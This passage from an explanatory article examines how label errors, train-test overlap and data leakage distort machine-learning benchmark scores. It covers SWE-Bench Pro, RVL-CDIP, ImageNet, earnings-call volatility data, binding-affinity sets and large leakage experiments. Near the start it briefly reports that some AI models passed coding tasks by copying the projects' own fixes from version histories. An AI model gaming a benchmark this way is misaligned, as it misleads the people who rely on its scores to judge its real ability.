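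OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks too, using an automated analysis of the models' attempts and failures to flag likely faults. It found roughly 30 percent of the tasks to be broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some of the flawed tasks were too strict and others too vague or misleading, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

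A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with 30% flawed tasks. A model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so this one must also have passed at least 34% of the flawed tasks (q ≥ 0.34 in the formula). Models could have passed some of these by guessing what a vague description meant, or by copying the developers' own fix, which always passes the tests written for it, however unfair they are to other solutions. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models independently, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Unfair tests therefore give models that copy an additional advantage over models that work out their own solutions.

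### Anomalies that nobody agrees on

For some tasks, a correct label may not exist. Anomaly detection programs search a series of measurements, such as machine readings, for unusual stretches, and the labels mark which stretches count as anomalies. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular datasets for this task and found labels in each that they considered wrong.

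One series from Yahoo contains a stretch where the signal is flat. The labels mark part of that stretch as an anomaly and another part as normal, so a program that flags the part labeled normal is scored as raising a false alarm. In another Yahoo series, the signal drops briefly at two points in almost the same way, but only one drop is labeled an anomaly. A NASA series from a Mars mission has three periods in which the signal freezes, and only one is labeled an anomaly.

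The taxi data from the company Numenta have the most debatable labels. The data record taxi demand in New York from July 2014 to January 2015, with five marked anomalies: the New York marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh argue that the marathon anomaly was caused by the clocks changing on the same day. They also found at least seven other events that deserve a label just as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over the death of Eric Garner.

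If Wu and Keogh are right, a program that detected all twelve events would have only five of its twelve alarms counted as correct. A program that detected only the seven unlabeled events would score zero, although it would have found more real disturbances than one that detected only the five labeled events. Each labeled event accounts for 20 percentage points of the detection rate, so one disputed label has a large effect. Dozens of papers have compared programs on this dataset.

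Wu and Keogh concede that the people who labeled the data may have had other information, such as a maintenance log, that justified the labels. They found no such information in the documentation of the NASA data. They recommend abandoning the old datasets instead of repairing them, and built a replacement in which each test series has exactly one anomaly. One example is a pulse recording with a subtle irregularity, which they confirmed using a heart recording made at the same time.

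### Wrong or only ambiguous

Auditors can overstate the number of wrong labels if they count every debatable label as an error. A page can be both a report and a memo, and a photograph can show two of the objects on the label list. In such cases the original label is defensible.

Larson and Leach's figure of 10.5% includes the 1.5% of pages that fit several categories, so it falls to 9.0% without them. It leaves out another 1% of pages on which the reviewers could not reach a decision. In their criteria, Larson and Leach describe the boundary between letters and memos as often unclear, but letters alone don't explain the result, since the rate across the other 15 categories is still about 9.1%. The reviewers' agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good but leaves room for argument about individual pages. The archive's staff may also have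 defined letters differently from the new criteria. That may explain some of the disputed memos, but it can't explain why a notice about a missing image is labeled an advertisement.

The same group used a different method for Tobacco3482, a smaller benchmark from the same archive. In *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) found that 11.7% of its 3,482 pages had the wrong category or fitted none. They separately counted 16.7% as having several valid categories. The archive lists more than one of the benchmark's ten categories for 134 of the 1,707 pages they could trace, which is independent evidence that ambiguity was common.

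They then examined the 554 mistakes of a leading model. In 147 cases it had given another valid answer, and in 49 the page had no valid category. Counting these 196 answers as correct would raise its accuracy from 84.0% to 89.7%. This correction is generous because it credits the model for pages with no right answer and doesn't penalize it for repeating wrong labels.

Northcutt and colleagues calculated corrected scores using only the images for which workers agreed on a single better label, which were 1,428 of the 2,916 with faulty ImageNet labels. They left out 597 images for which workers thought both the original and the suggested label applied, 293 for which neither did, and 598 with no majority. They also asked experts to check a sample of images that the program had not flagged, and the experts found a fault in 16% of them. This suggests that nearly 20% of ImageNet's labels have some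 problem, more than three times the headline figure of 6%, but most of these problems are ambiguity. The experts saw a clearly better label for only 3.2% of the unflagged images, and for most of the others they faulted, both labels were valid.

The experts also accepted the program's suggested label less often than the online workers did, 17.7% of the time compared with 24.7% on the same flagged images. The workers could choose only the original label, the suggested one, both or neither, and they more often chose the suggestion when the experts thought neither fitted. Corrected labels can therefore contain errors too.

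*Are We Done with MMLU?* separates wrong answer keys from questions that are unclear or have several correct answers. Yue and Vance left six of their 69 questions unresolved. Attempts to improve a test can also create ambiguity. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a language model wrote additional options that were meant to be wrong, but some turned out to be correct.

Whether a label is wrong or the item is ambiguous matters less for the score than for how the item is fixed. A model loses a point if it gives a valid answer that the key doesn't list, just as it does if it answers correctly and the key is wrong. The dataset's maintainers can replace a wrong key, but for an ambiguous item they have to accept several answers or drop the item. Dropping items makes the test easier. When Larson and Leach removed the faulty and doubtful pages from RVL-CDIP's test set, every model's accuracy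 rose by 2.3 to 6.8 points, so scores on the cleaned set can't be compared with those published earlier.

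## The same company, page or molecule in training and test

A benchmark with correct dates and labels can still give a misleading score if the same companies, pages or molecules appear in both its training and test data. A model that recognizes an item from training can repeat the label that item usually had, and you can't tell from the score whether the model learned anything else.

Earnings calls are a good example. Tesla's shares usually move much more after results than Johnson & Johnson's, and Yu and colleagues found that each company's volatility after results tends to follow its own pattern. Product and manager names identify the company in almost every paragraph of a transcript. A model trained on eight volatile Tesla calls can therefore predict high volatility for the ninth from those names alone, whatever the managers say about the quarter. Its forecast will often be good, but this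 method won't work for a company that isn't in the training data.

### Counting a company's other calls

Yu and colleagues measure this overlap with overlapping earnings per ticker, which is the number of calls that the test companies have in the training and validation data, divided by the number of test companies. A value of 0 means that no test company appears in that data, and 2 means that the average test company has two calls there.

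| Dataset | Calls | Companies | Test calls | Training calls by test companies | Overlap measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC | 559 | 272 | 112 | 178 | 1.59 |
| MAEC 2015 | 765 | 527 | 154 | 94 | 0.61 |
| MAEC 2016 | 1,400 | 908 | 280 | 215 | 0.77 |
| DEC, tested on the first quarter of 2021 | 1,800 | 90 | 90 | 720 | 8 |
| DEC, tested on the last quarter of 2023 | 1,800 | 90 | 90 | 1,710 | 19 |

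Yu and colleagues test on one quarter of DEC at a time and train on all earlier quarters, so the measure rises by one each quarter, from 0 to 19.

Because the measure is an average, it doesn't show how unevenly the overlap is distributed. The 94 training calls in MAEC 2015 can belong to at most 94 of the 154 test companies, so at least 60 of those companies have no training calls. The test set mixes companies that appear in training with companies that don't, and a single error figure covers both.

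### Random numbers in place of transcripts

Because DEC has high overlap, Yu and colleagues could use it to test how much of a model's success comes from recognizing the company. They used six methods to turn each transcript into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. Some methods used the transcript itself, and others used a summary or analysis of it by OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They then trained a small neural network to predict volatility from the vectors.

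For comparison, they replaced the transcripts with random vectors. In one version, all calls by the same company had the same vector, which identified the company but contained nothing about what anyone said. In another, every call had its own vector, which removed the company's identity as well. They also calculated two averages that need no training, one of the company's own past labels and one of all companies' past labels. The errors below are averages over the 12 quarters from 2021 to 2023 and the four window lengths.

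| Basis of the prediction | Identifies the company? | Average MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the company's past labels | Yes | 0.252 |
| Transcript vectors, six versions | Yes | 0.260–0.269 |
| One random vector per company | Yes | 0.265 |
| Average of all companies' past labels | No | 0.307 |
| A new random vector for every call | No | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o or Gemini reading the transcript and forecasting directly | Yes | 0.339–0.345 |

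The random vectors that identified the company did as well as the transcripts. The network could learn that a particular vector went with high volatility, just as it could with a company's name. When the random vectors no longer identified the company, the error rose by about a fifth. This was worse than the plain average of all companies, probably because the network had learned accidental patterns in the random numbers.

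The year-by-year results fit this explanation. In 2021, when each company had 8 to 11 earlier calls, all six transcript versions beat the random company vectors. In 2022 and 2023, the random vectors matched the best transcript version. A network needs several examples to learn what a random vector stands for, but a transcript can also reveal general information, such as the company's industry.

The company's past average had the lowest error overall, but the best transcript version, which used Gemini's summaries, beat it in 5 of the 12 quarters. With only 90 test calls in each quarter, neither this record nor the overall gap of 0.008 is strong evidence that either method is better. The much larger gap between the methods that can identify the company and those that cannot is harder to explain by chance.

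Suppose that each label is the sum of a company's typical level, which has variance B across companies, and a call-specific part with variance W. Predicting the average of all companies then gives an expected squared error of B + W. Predicting a company's average over n past calls gives W + W/n, because that average has variance W/n around the company's typical level. The company's own average is therefore better only if n is larger than W/B.

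On DEC, companies had 13.5 past calls on average, and the two errors of 0.307 and 0.252 imply that W is about 0.235 and B about 0.072. With these values, a company's own history would be the better predictor after four calls. This estimate is rough because it ignores market-wide changes from one quarter to the next.

Test companies in the older datasets have far fewer past calls. On MAEC 2016, the company's own average had a larger error than the average of all companies (0.271 against 0.230), and on MAEC 2015 the two errors were nearly equal. On EC, the company's own average had the smaller error (0.349 against 0.399), although EC's overlap measure is only 1.59. This may be because companies differ more in EC. The faulty dates could contribute to these differences, since they give calmer labels to companies that always publish in the morning.

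### What similar transcripts prove

Yu and colleagues also used cosine similarity to check whether transcripts from the same company resemble each other. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The average was 0.937 within a company and 0.738 across the whole dataset. Both figures include the random company vectors, which are identical within a company by design. Without them, the averages for the six transcript versions were 0.926 and 0.736.

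Only the difference between these two figures is informative. A similarity of 0.736 doesn't mean that calls by different companies have much in common, because the random vectors that were new for every call also had a similarity of about 0.75 with one another. That is the expected value for vectors of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The second check correlated the models' predictions with the company's past average. The mean correlation was 0.847, or 0.841 without the random company vectors. For random vectors that did not identify the company, it was 0.18 in 2021 and almost zero afterwards. A correlation of 0.84 means that the company averages account for about 70% of the variation in the transcript models' predictions. The other 30% came from something else in the transcripts or from noise, and did not make the forecasts better than the plain averages.

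These checks show that the company is easy to recognize from the vectors and that the networks' forecasts closely followed its past volatility, but not that the content of earnings calls is useless. Two calls can be nearly identical except for one important sentence, such as a lowered sales forecast, which hardly changes a vector that represents an hour of talk. Even a good forecast should correlate highly with past volatility, since volatile companies tend to stay volatile.

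The test also depended on a simple network trained on at most 1,710 calls from 90 companies. A stricter test would measure whether adding a transcript improves a forecast that already uses the company's history. Yu and colleagues instead compared the transcripts and the averages as alternatives. Brini added text to a forecast based on other data and found a small but statistically significant gain, though for returns and not for volatility.

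### The score as a mixture

When part of a test set also appears in the training data, the published score is a weighted average of two scores. If p is the share of test items that the model has already seen, u its score on unseen items and s its score on seen items, then

score = (1 − p)u + ps

Suppose that 35.2% of the test items also appear in the training data, and that a model is right on 90% of the unseen items and 98% of the seen ones. Its published accuracy is 0.648 × 0.90 + 0.352 × 0.98 = 92.8%, but a user should expect 90% on new items. The difference of 2.8 points is p(s − u), where p is the share of test items that also appear in the training data, and s and u are the model's accuracy on seen and unseen items. Even a large overlap therefore does little harm if the model does nearly as well on unseen items as on seen ones.

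The formula holds for any metric that averages over items, including accuracy and MSE, but not for AUC or correlation, which depend on how items compare with one another.

The repeated items may be easier than the others, so a gap between s and u does not prove that the model remembered anything. One way to check is to test a model that never trained on the dataset. If it also does better on the repeated items, at least part of the gap comes from the items themselves.

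### Copied pages and stamped numbers in RVL-CDIP

The 35.2% in the example is the real figure for RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach found that 14,076 of the 40,000 test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. They count two scans of the same page as well as two copies of one form filled in differently, such as two purchase orders. A form's layout usually reveals the type of document, whatever the entries are.

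The share is 82% for specifications and 69% for invoices, which often use standard forms, but only 4% for handwritten pages and 2% for file folders. The validation set has nearly the same overall share as the test set, 35.4%. Duplicates are therefore spread through the whole collection, and drawing a new random split would not remove them. The true shares are probably higher, because the search missed about one matching pair in six when Larson and Leach compared it with their own judgments.

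Scoring the models only on the test pages without a detected duplicate lowered their accuracy by 1.8 to 4.2 points. Part of this drop occurs because pages with faulty or doubtful labels have duplicates less often, so removing the duplicates raises their share of the test set from 11.8% to 13.1%. After Larson and Leach corrected the labels and retrained the models, the drop was 0.9 to 3.1 points. The formula then gives the accuracy on the seen pages.

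| Model, retrained on corrected labels | All test pages | Pages without a duplicate (u) | Pages with a duplicate (s, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 97.5% | 96.6% | about 99% |
| Linear classifier on text only | 93.4% | 90.3% | about 99% |

Both models score almost perfectly on pages with a near-copy in the training data. They differ by more than six points on the other pages, but by only about four points overall.

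Models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP serve as a control. When Larson and Leach left out the duplicates, the accuracy of the five that look at the page image changed by between −0.1 and +1.4 points on the original labels, so the remaining pages are not noticeably harder to classify from the image. The evidence is weaker for models that read only the text. The accuracy of four language models changed by between −2.6 and +0.3 points, which suggests that some of the text-only classifier's drop may come from harder pages. Larson and Leach did not retrain any model after removing the duplicates from the training data, so the figures for models trained on RVL-CDIP still reflect training on many repeated pages.

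A test page with no duplicate in the training data can still have related pages there, and the identification numbers stamped on the pages can reveal them. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on these stamps alone. Its inputs were the stamp's position, size, format and leading characters, and the categories of the training pages with the nearest numbers. It classified 69.2% of the test pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI image model that was not trained on RVL-CDIP, classified 43.7% correctly using the whole page.

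The dataset's file names also contain the stamped numbers, and a classifier that used only the file name reached 68.8%. This is probably because the tobacco companies kept similar documents in the same files, and the parties to the lawsuits then numbered each file in sequence. A random split puts pages from one file in both training and test, so a test page's number is close to those of training pages that tend to have the same label. Sometimes a single digit is enough to predict the label, since about 99.9% of the stamps on handwritten pages start with a 5.

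The 69% figure shows how much the stamps reveal, but a model that reads the whole page depends on them far less. When Larson and Leach erased the stamps from the test pages, the image models they had trained lost 3.1 to 4.8 points of accuracy, and Donut, a published document model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. When they erased the stamps from the training pages too, the neural networks could mostly find the category from the rest of the page, and their accuracy was only 0.3 to 1.0 points below the original.

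### Photographs on both lists

Image harmonization programs adjust the color and lighting of an object pasted into a photograph to match its surroundings. The standard benchmark, iHarmony4, takes real photographs and recolors one object in each. The program has to restore the original, and its error is the mean squared error (MSE) between the pixels of its output and those of the original. One photograph can produce several test images with different recolorings. The benchmark's builders said that no photograph would appear in both the training and test data, so that models could not memorize the answers.

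Buljić and Muminović (2026), in *Only Means Only*, found 1,399 photographs in both the training and test lists. They identified the original photograph from part of each file name. Comparing full file names or file contents would not reveal the overlap, because each recolored version is a different file. The shared photographs account for 1,822 of the 7,404 test images, or 24.6%.

| Program | Error on test images with a shared photograph | Error on the other test images | Error on the official test set |
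|---|---|---|---|
| DoveNet | 69.4 | 140.2 | 122.8 |
| Harmonizer | 26.4 | 133.4 | 107.1 |
| The researchers' own program | 48.8 | 149.5 | 124.7 |

The official errors are weighted averages, as in the formula. For Harmonizer, 0.754 × 133.4 + 0.246 × 26.4 gives 107.1. The error is five times lower on the shared images, but memorization does not explain most of the gap. About 99% of the shared images come from one of the benchmark's four source collections, which supplies only 44% of the others. Within that collection, the error on shared images was only about 1.5 to 1.6 times lower.

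The shared images also tend to have smaller recolored objects, which lowers an error averaged over the whole picture. When Buljić and Muminović compared shared images with others from the same collection that had objects of similar size, they found no clear difference for any of the three programs. The estimates were between −2.9 and +2.1, and all three uncertainty ranges included zero. Another program, DiffHarmony, did worse on the shared images than on the others.

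Overlap may still have helped these programs slightly. The comparison could have missed effects below about 6 to 16 units, depending on the program, and every program had trained with the shared photographs. Buljić and Muminović tried to settle the question by retraining without those photographs, but the experiment did not follow their plan and was inconclusive. They released a test list of 5,581 images that excludes the shared photographs, so anyone can rescore a published program without retraining it.

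### Gene and drug experiments

In a benchmark built from scientific measurements, the answer to one question can appear in the background material for another. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) disclose this problem in their dataset, EDB-Bio, in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Each question states a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers a gene's activity in a particular line of cancer cells, and lists up to 16 related experimental results. The model gives the probability that the hypothesis is true, and the label comes from an experiment left out of the question.

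Igoe and colleagues left the experiment that decides each question out of that question's list of evidence, but not out of other questions' lists. They then split the questions at random into training and test sets. An experiment that decides a test question can therefore appear, with its result, as evidence in a training question.

| Part of the dataset | Possible measurements | Share of them that appears as training evidence | Test questions whose answer appears in training or validation evidence |
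|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of drugs on genes in cancer cells | about 115 million | 0.39% | 11 of 2,000 (0.6%) |
| Genes that cancer cells need in order to grow | about 2.4 million | 15.1% | 202 of 2,000 (10.1%) |
| Published links between genetic variants and traits | 198,001 | 92.5% | 1,065 of 2,000 (53.2%) |

All three parts used the same random split, but the overlap is almost 100 times larger in the last than in the first. There are so many combinations of drug, gene and cell line that two questions rarely use the same one. Variants and traits are linked only where a study has reported an association, so those questions draw on a much smaller pool. Choosing closely related experiments as evidence, which made the questions more realistic, also increased the overlap.

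Removing the overlapping questions hardly changed the scores. The main metric was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Averaged over the three parts, it changed by at most 0.005 for the models Igoe and colleagues had trained, and AUC changed by at most 0.006. The order of the seven models stayed the same. Models not trained on EDB-Bio also did better on the overlapping questions, which suggests that those questions are easier. The part on genes that cancer cells need was the only one where the trained models gained from the overlap and the untrained ones did not, and that gain was about 0.004.

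The overlap was therefore widespread but mostly harmless here, perhaps because one result among hundreds of thousands has little effect on a model. Keeping all questions about one gene on the same side of the split would remove the overlap from the first two parts. It wouldn't work for the third, where the evidence for one question can involve other genes, variants and traits. Igoe and colleagues suggest instead choosing the evidence after the split and leaving out every measurement that determines the answer to a test question.

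### Proteins and drug molecules

Drug researchers use models to predict how strongly a small molecule, called a ligand, binds to a protein. Many of these models are trained on PDBbind, a database of protein–ligand structures with measured binding strengths, and tested on small, high-quality sets. A common test set has 285 protein–ligand pairs. According to *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions*, none of these pairs is in the training data, but all of the proteins and a third of the ligands are. A search for duplicate pairs would miss this overlap, which could let a model learn that a certain protein usually binds its ligands strongly, much as it could learn that Tesla's shares are volatile.

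In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) reorganized the PDBBind database so that training and test data do not share highly similar proteins or ligands, then retrained four existing prediction methods. They also assembled a separate test set from protein–ligand structures published since 2020. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength fell by 0.10 to 0.20 for several published methods on the reorganized data.

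In 2025 Graber and colleagues published another version, PDBbind CleanSplit, in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*. Their filter compares three-dimensional structures to remove overlap with the usual test benchmark, CASF, and to thin out repeated structures within the training data. Leading models scored substantially lower after retraining on the filtered data, while the team's own model still scored high. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) notes that a method from 2020 came second on this split and that methods from 2023 and 2024 did significantly worse.

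The drop on CleanSplit is probably not all due to lost memorization. Filtering also leaves fewer training examples, which can lower a model's score on any test. Removing the same number of structures at random and retraining would show how much of the drop comes from the smaller training set. The smaller set does not explain the newer methods' poor results as easily, because every method trained on the same reduced data.

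LIT-PCBA is a benchmark for finding the few molecules that act on a given protein among many that do not. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) reports that 2,491 inactive molecules are in both the training and the validation data for its 15 proteins. For one protein, the enzyme ALDH1, 323 pairs of active molecules have one molecule in the training data and the other in the validation data, with a structural similarity of at least 0.6, where 1 means that their structural descriptions match completely. Many of these pairs score above 0.9. In two cases, a molecule that the benchmark supplies as an example of what to look for is also in the training or validation data. A model could benefit from memorizing these molecules, but the counts don't measure how much this raised any published score.

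### When overlap is legitimate

A model that forecasts for companies in its training data can fairly use their past volatility, which is available before the next call. Yu and colleagues count DEC's high overlap measure as a strength because it lets a model follow a company over a long period. But results on DEC don't show how a model would do on a company that has just gone public, and they are weak evidence for claims about language. If the model is allowed to identify the company, the right baseline is that company's own average volatility. If a transcript model beats only the average over all companies, its advantage may come from the company's name.

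The same distinction applies in drug research, where chemists often look for a new molecule that binds to a protein they have studied for years. A test with known proteins and unfamiliar molecules is realistic for that work, but for a newly discovered protein the test should contain unfamiliar proteins too. Whether RVL-CDIP's repeated forms are a fault also depends on the use. An office that receives the same purchase order form every day would want a model to recognize it. Offices today don't receive the tobacco companies' decades-old forms, so high accuracy on them has little value. Larson and Leach tested their image models on 1,002 documents from other sources and found accuracy 9 to 20 points lower than on the RVL-CDIP test pages, even after retraining on corrected labels.

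Training and test data can share many concepts but few exact names, which changes what a benchmark tests. Leaman, Islamaj and Lu (2026), in *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?*, examined nine collections of medical texts that test whether a model can find the names of diseases, chemicals or cell types and, in some cases, match them to entries in a standard list. They measured overlap as the number of distinct items found in both training and test data, divided by the number found in either. In CellLink, a collection about cell types, the overlap was 9.1% for exact names but 40.6% for the concepts they refer to. CellLink therefore mainly tests whether a model can match new wording to familiar cell types, such as "resting CD4 memory T cells". In BioID, which covers several kinds of names, only 14.2% of the concepts overlapped, so a model meets far more concepts that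 were not in its training data.

These percentages count each concept once, however often it appears, so they are not values of p in the formula for mixed scores. A few common concepts could make up most of a test set, so even a collection with a concept overlap of 14% may consist largely of familiar items.

Removing duplicates doesn't make a test evidence of how well a model works on data from new places or sources. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *CropCop*, collected 117,546 photographs of healthy and diseased plants, already divided into training, validation and test folders. They found 3,233 pairs of duplicates split across these folders, 2,876 of them exact copies. They removed most of the duplicates and divided the images again, keeping related ones together. A model trained on the new split chose the correct category, out of 120, for 98.5% of the test images.

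The test images still came from the same websites and collections as the training images, and photographs from one source often have more in common than their subject. Ahmed and Abbas trained simple classifiers on features that contain almost no information about plant disease. One that used only the borders and framing of the photographs was right 23.7% of the time, and one that used technical data about the image files was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for guessing. The full model may rely on such cues to some extent, and the test can't show this because the cues are equally useful in the test set. Measuring the model's accuracy outside these sources would require photographs from other farms.

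## How large the distortion is and when it changes a ranking

An error in constructing a dataset can change the models' scores, their ranking, or the conclusion a researcher draws from comparing them, and one can change without the others. Moving the windows of morning earnings calls by one session raised four models' errors by about a fifth but did not change their ranking. Correcting RVL-CDIP's test labels hardly changed the leading model's score but moved a simpler model ahead of it.

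An error reverses the order of two models when the weaker model's extra gain from it is larger than the true gap between them. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 90% and 88%. If duplicated test pages add five points to both, the ranking stays correct. If they add one point to the better model and four to the other, the weaker model leads by 92% to 91%, although the average distortion is only half as large.

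### One fault at a time on 2,047 datasets

The broadest measurements come from Roth, who ran each analysis twice on 2,047 data tables with yes-or-no labels, once correctly and once with a single deliberate fault. Both runs used the same random seed and the same split of the rows into five parts, each used once as test data. The typical table had about 1,900 rows and 18 columns.

| Fault | Average change in AUC |
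|---|---|
| Scaling, encoding or condensing the columns with the test rows included | −0.007 to +0.001 |
| Choosing the best of ten model configurations by test score | +0.040 |
| Running a model with ten random seeds and reporting the best run | +0.045 |
| Using the test score to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Replacing each category with its average label, test rows included | +0.021 |
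| Selecting input columns with the test rows included, ordinary tables | +0.001 |
| The same in tables with many columns for their number of rows | +0.018 |
| Putting copies of test rows into the training data, at 10% duplication | +0.013 to +0.026 for flexible models |
| Splitting time-ordered data at random | +0.023 where the data have real timestamps |

The fault in the first row made almost no difference, although textbooks warn about it most. Scaling a column requires only its average and spread, and adding a few hundred rows barely changes either.

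Choosing a model by its test score matters much more. Every test score contains some luck, and the highest of several tends to be a lucky one. If ten models are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 0.01, the highest score will be about 0.015 too high on average.

Part of the 0.040 reflects real differences in quality between configurations rather than luck, because Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random. Roth estimated the luck by measuring the gain from choosing among random seeds, which should not differ in quality. On this assumption, luck accounts for 88% of the gain at 2,000 rows and 8% at 100,000.

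The gain from picking the best seed fell suspiciously sharply, from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000. If the gain were luck that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it should have fallen only to about 0.037. Between these sizes, Roth also switched from 239 datasets to a group of about 150 larger ones, which may explain part of the drop.

The baseline is also slightly off. With only one configuration to choose from, the two procedures should have scored the same, but the faulty one scored 0.021 lower. Such a consistent gap over some 2,000 datasets can't be chance, so the procedures must differ in another way, which makes 0.040 a rough figure. The figure for seeds is uncertain too. In a separate experiment, choosing the best of ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed.

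Duplicated rows raised AUC far more for some models than for others. Naive Bayes, which keeps only summary statistics for each column, gained least, followed by logistic regression, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, nearest-neighbor classifiers and single decision trees, which gained most. An unrestricted decision tree can grow a separate branch for every training row, so it can reproduce the label of any test row that also appears in the training data. Decision trees gained 0.011 more than logistic regression at 5% duplication and 0.064 more at 30%. At the higher level, a tree whose true AUC is 0.03 below that of the regression would appear to beat it by 0.034.

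For time-ordered data, Roth compared random splits with splits that always train on earlier rows and test on later ones, keeping the amount of training data equal. Only 14 datasets had real timestamps, and on these, random splits raised the score by 0.023 on average. The average difference was −0.006 on 92 tables of currency prices, where past prices hardly help to predict later ones, and 0.002 on 23 tables whose supposed time column was something else. Random splits gave higher scores on only eight of the 14 datasets. The difference was 0.12 on a sample of credit-card transactions but 0.013 on the full set, so the average depends heavily on a few tables.

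The effects also can't be added together. When Roth put four faults into one analysis, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 92% of datasets.

Roth worked alone and also develops a software package meant to prevent such faults. The study covers only yes-or-no predictions from tables, and its faults are artificial. None of the experiments involves wrong labels. Roth used only one dataset to test the effect of having rows about the same entity on both sides of a split, and that effect was about 0.01. Roth points out that public datasets rarely keep the identifiers needed for such a test, so the result is weak evidence about medical or customer data.

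*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports comparable figures from a smaller experiment with a similar design, which used eight datasets and three kinds of model. Replacing categories with their average label raised AUC by 0.024, and copying 20% of the test rows into the training data raised it by 0.015. Including the test rows when scaling the data had no measurable effect.

Sharma also explains why the effect of the average-label fault varies so much. A test row's label makes up about half of the average that the model receives as input if the category has only two rows, and a fiftieth if it has fifty. In a test with an invented category unrelated to the label, the fault added 0.059 to AUC at two rows per category and 0.006 at fifty. The effect also depends on the correct AUC. The fault added 0.098 on a survey about extramarital affairs, where the correct AUC was 0.70, and nothing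 on a wine dataset, where it was already 0.997.

### Faults that favor one kind of model

In Sharma's experiment, copied test rows raised the AUC of random forests by 0.026 and that of logistic regression by 0.007. Selecting input columns with the test labels visible added about 0.025 for logistic regression and 0.007 for random forests. The copied rows would shift a comparison of the two models by almost 0.02 in favor of random forests, and the column selection would shift it by nearly as much in favor of logistic regression. A reader who knows only that a dataset has leakage therefore can't tell which model benefited.

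Other faults raise every model's score by nearly the same amount. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared ten models that detect heart disease from survey answers. With all the survey questions as inputs, the models had AUCs between 0.8905 and 0.8933, about the level earlier papers had reported. But two of the questions concern things that normally follow a diagnosis. Without those two questions, each model's AUC fell by 0.049 to 0.051, to between 0.8395 and 0.8440.

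The leak raised AUC by about 18 times the original gap between the best and worst models, but comparing the models could not have revealed it. A researcher who had tried only one of them might have credited that model for an AUC of 0.89 that any of the ten would have reached.

Rankings can change without any fault in the data. Roth found that rerunning a random forest with a different seed reversed which algorithm came first in about 10% of cases. On 31 of 100 datasets, whether logistic regression or a random forest won depended on which of six standard metrics was used. The 95% confidence intervals that researchers usually compute from five-fold cross-validation contained a careful estimate of the true score only 55% of the time. If two models swap places after a correction, the swap is evidence about the error only if the scores changed by more than a new seed would change them.

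### Correcting RVL-CDIP's faults together

A real benchmark may have several faults at once, which makes them harder to isolate than artificial ones. Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on RVL-CDIP with the labels corrected and the identification stamps erased, then tested them on corrected pages that had no detected duplicate in the training data. All 13 scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original benchmark. Larson and Leach also measured the effect of each correction on its own. The table shows the changes for five of the models in percentage points, which Larson and Leach rounded separately.

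| Model | Original accuracy | Labels corrected | Stamps erased | Duplicates left out | Sum of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | +2.7 | −0.3 | −1.8 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| LayoutLM | 93.4% | +3.3 | −0.8 | −2.4 | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| Linear classifier on text and image features | 93.1% | +4.0 | −0.3 | −2.5 | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| AlexNet, an image network from 2012 | 89.3% | +3.5 | −0.8 | −3.5 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
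| Linear classifier on text only | 88.9% | +4.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 | +0.1 | +1.3 |

The wrong labels had lowered the scores, while the duplicates and stamps had raised them. For the text-only classifier, the two largest effects each moved the score by more than four points but nearly cancelled, so its original score of 88.9% is only 1.4 points below the fully corrected 90.3%.

Fixing only one fault can therefore make a score less accurate. Someone who corrected only the labels would report 93.4% for this classifier, which is 3.1 points too high. If we take the fully corrected score as the best estimate of the truth, correcting only the labels moved the original scores of nine of the 13 models further from it and three closer. Removing only the duplicates moved all 13 further away, because it lowered scores that the full correction raised.

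Each model's fully corrected score is also 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than expected from the three separate effects, mainly because pages without a duplicate more often have faulty or doubtful labels. Part of the accuracy lost by leaving out the duplicates is therefore due to the old labels and disappears once those labels are corrected.

The stamps overlap with the labels in a similar way. When image models were trained on corrected labels, erasing the stamps from the test pages lowered their scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points, less than half the drop seen after training on the original labels.

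The corrections changed the models' scores more than their order. LayoutLMv3 stayed first, and the models in fourth to sixth place kept their positions. LayoutLM dropped from second to third, 0.8 points behind the classifier on text and image features, which uses a ready-made image model and requires no neural-network training. At the bottom, four models that had been within 0.6 points of one another changed places, and AlexNet fell from tenth to last.

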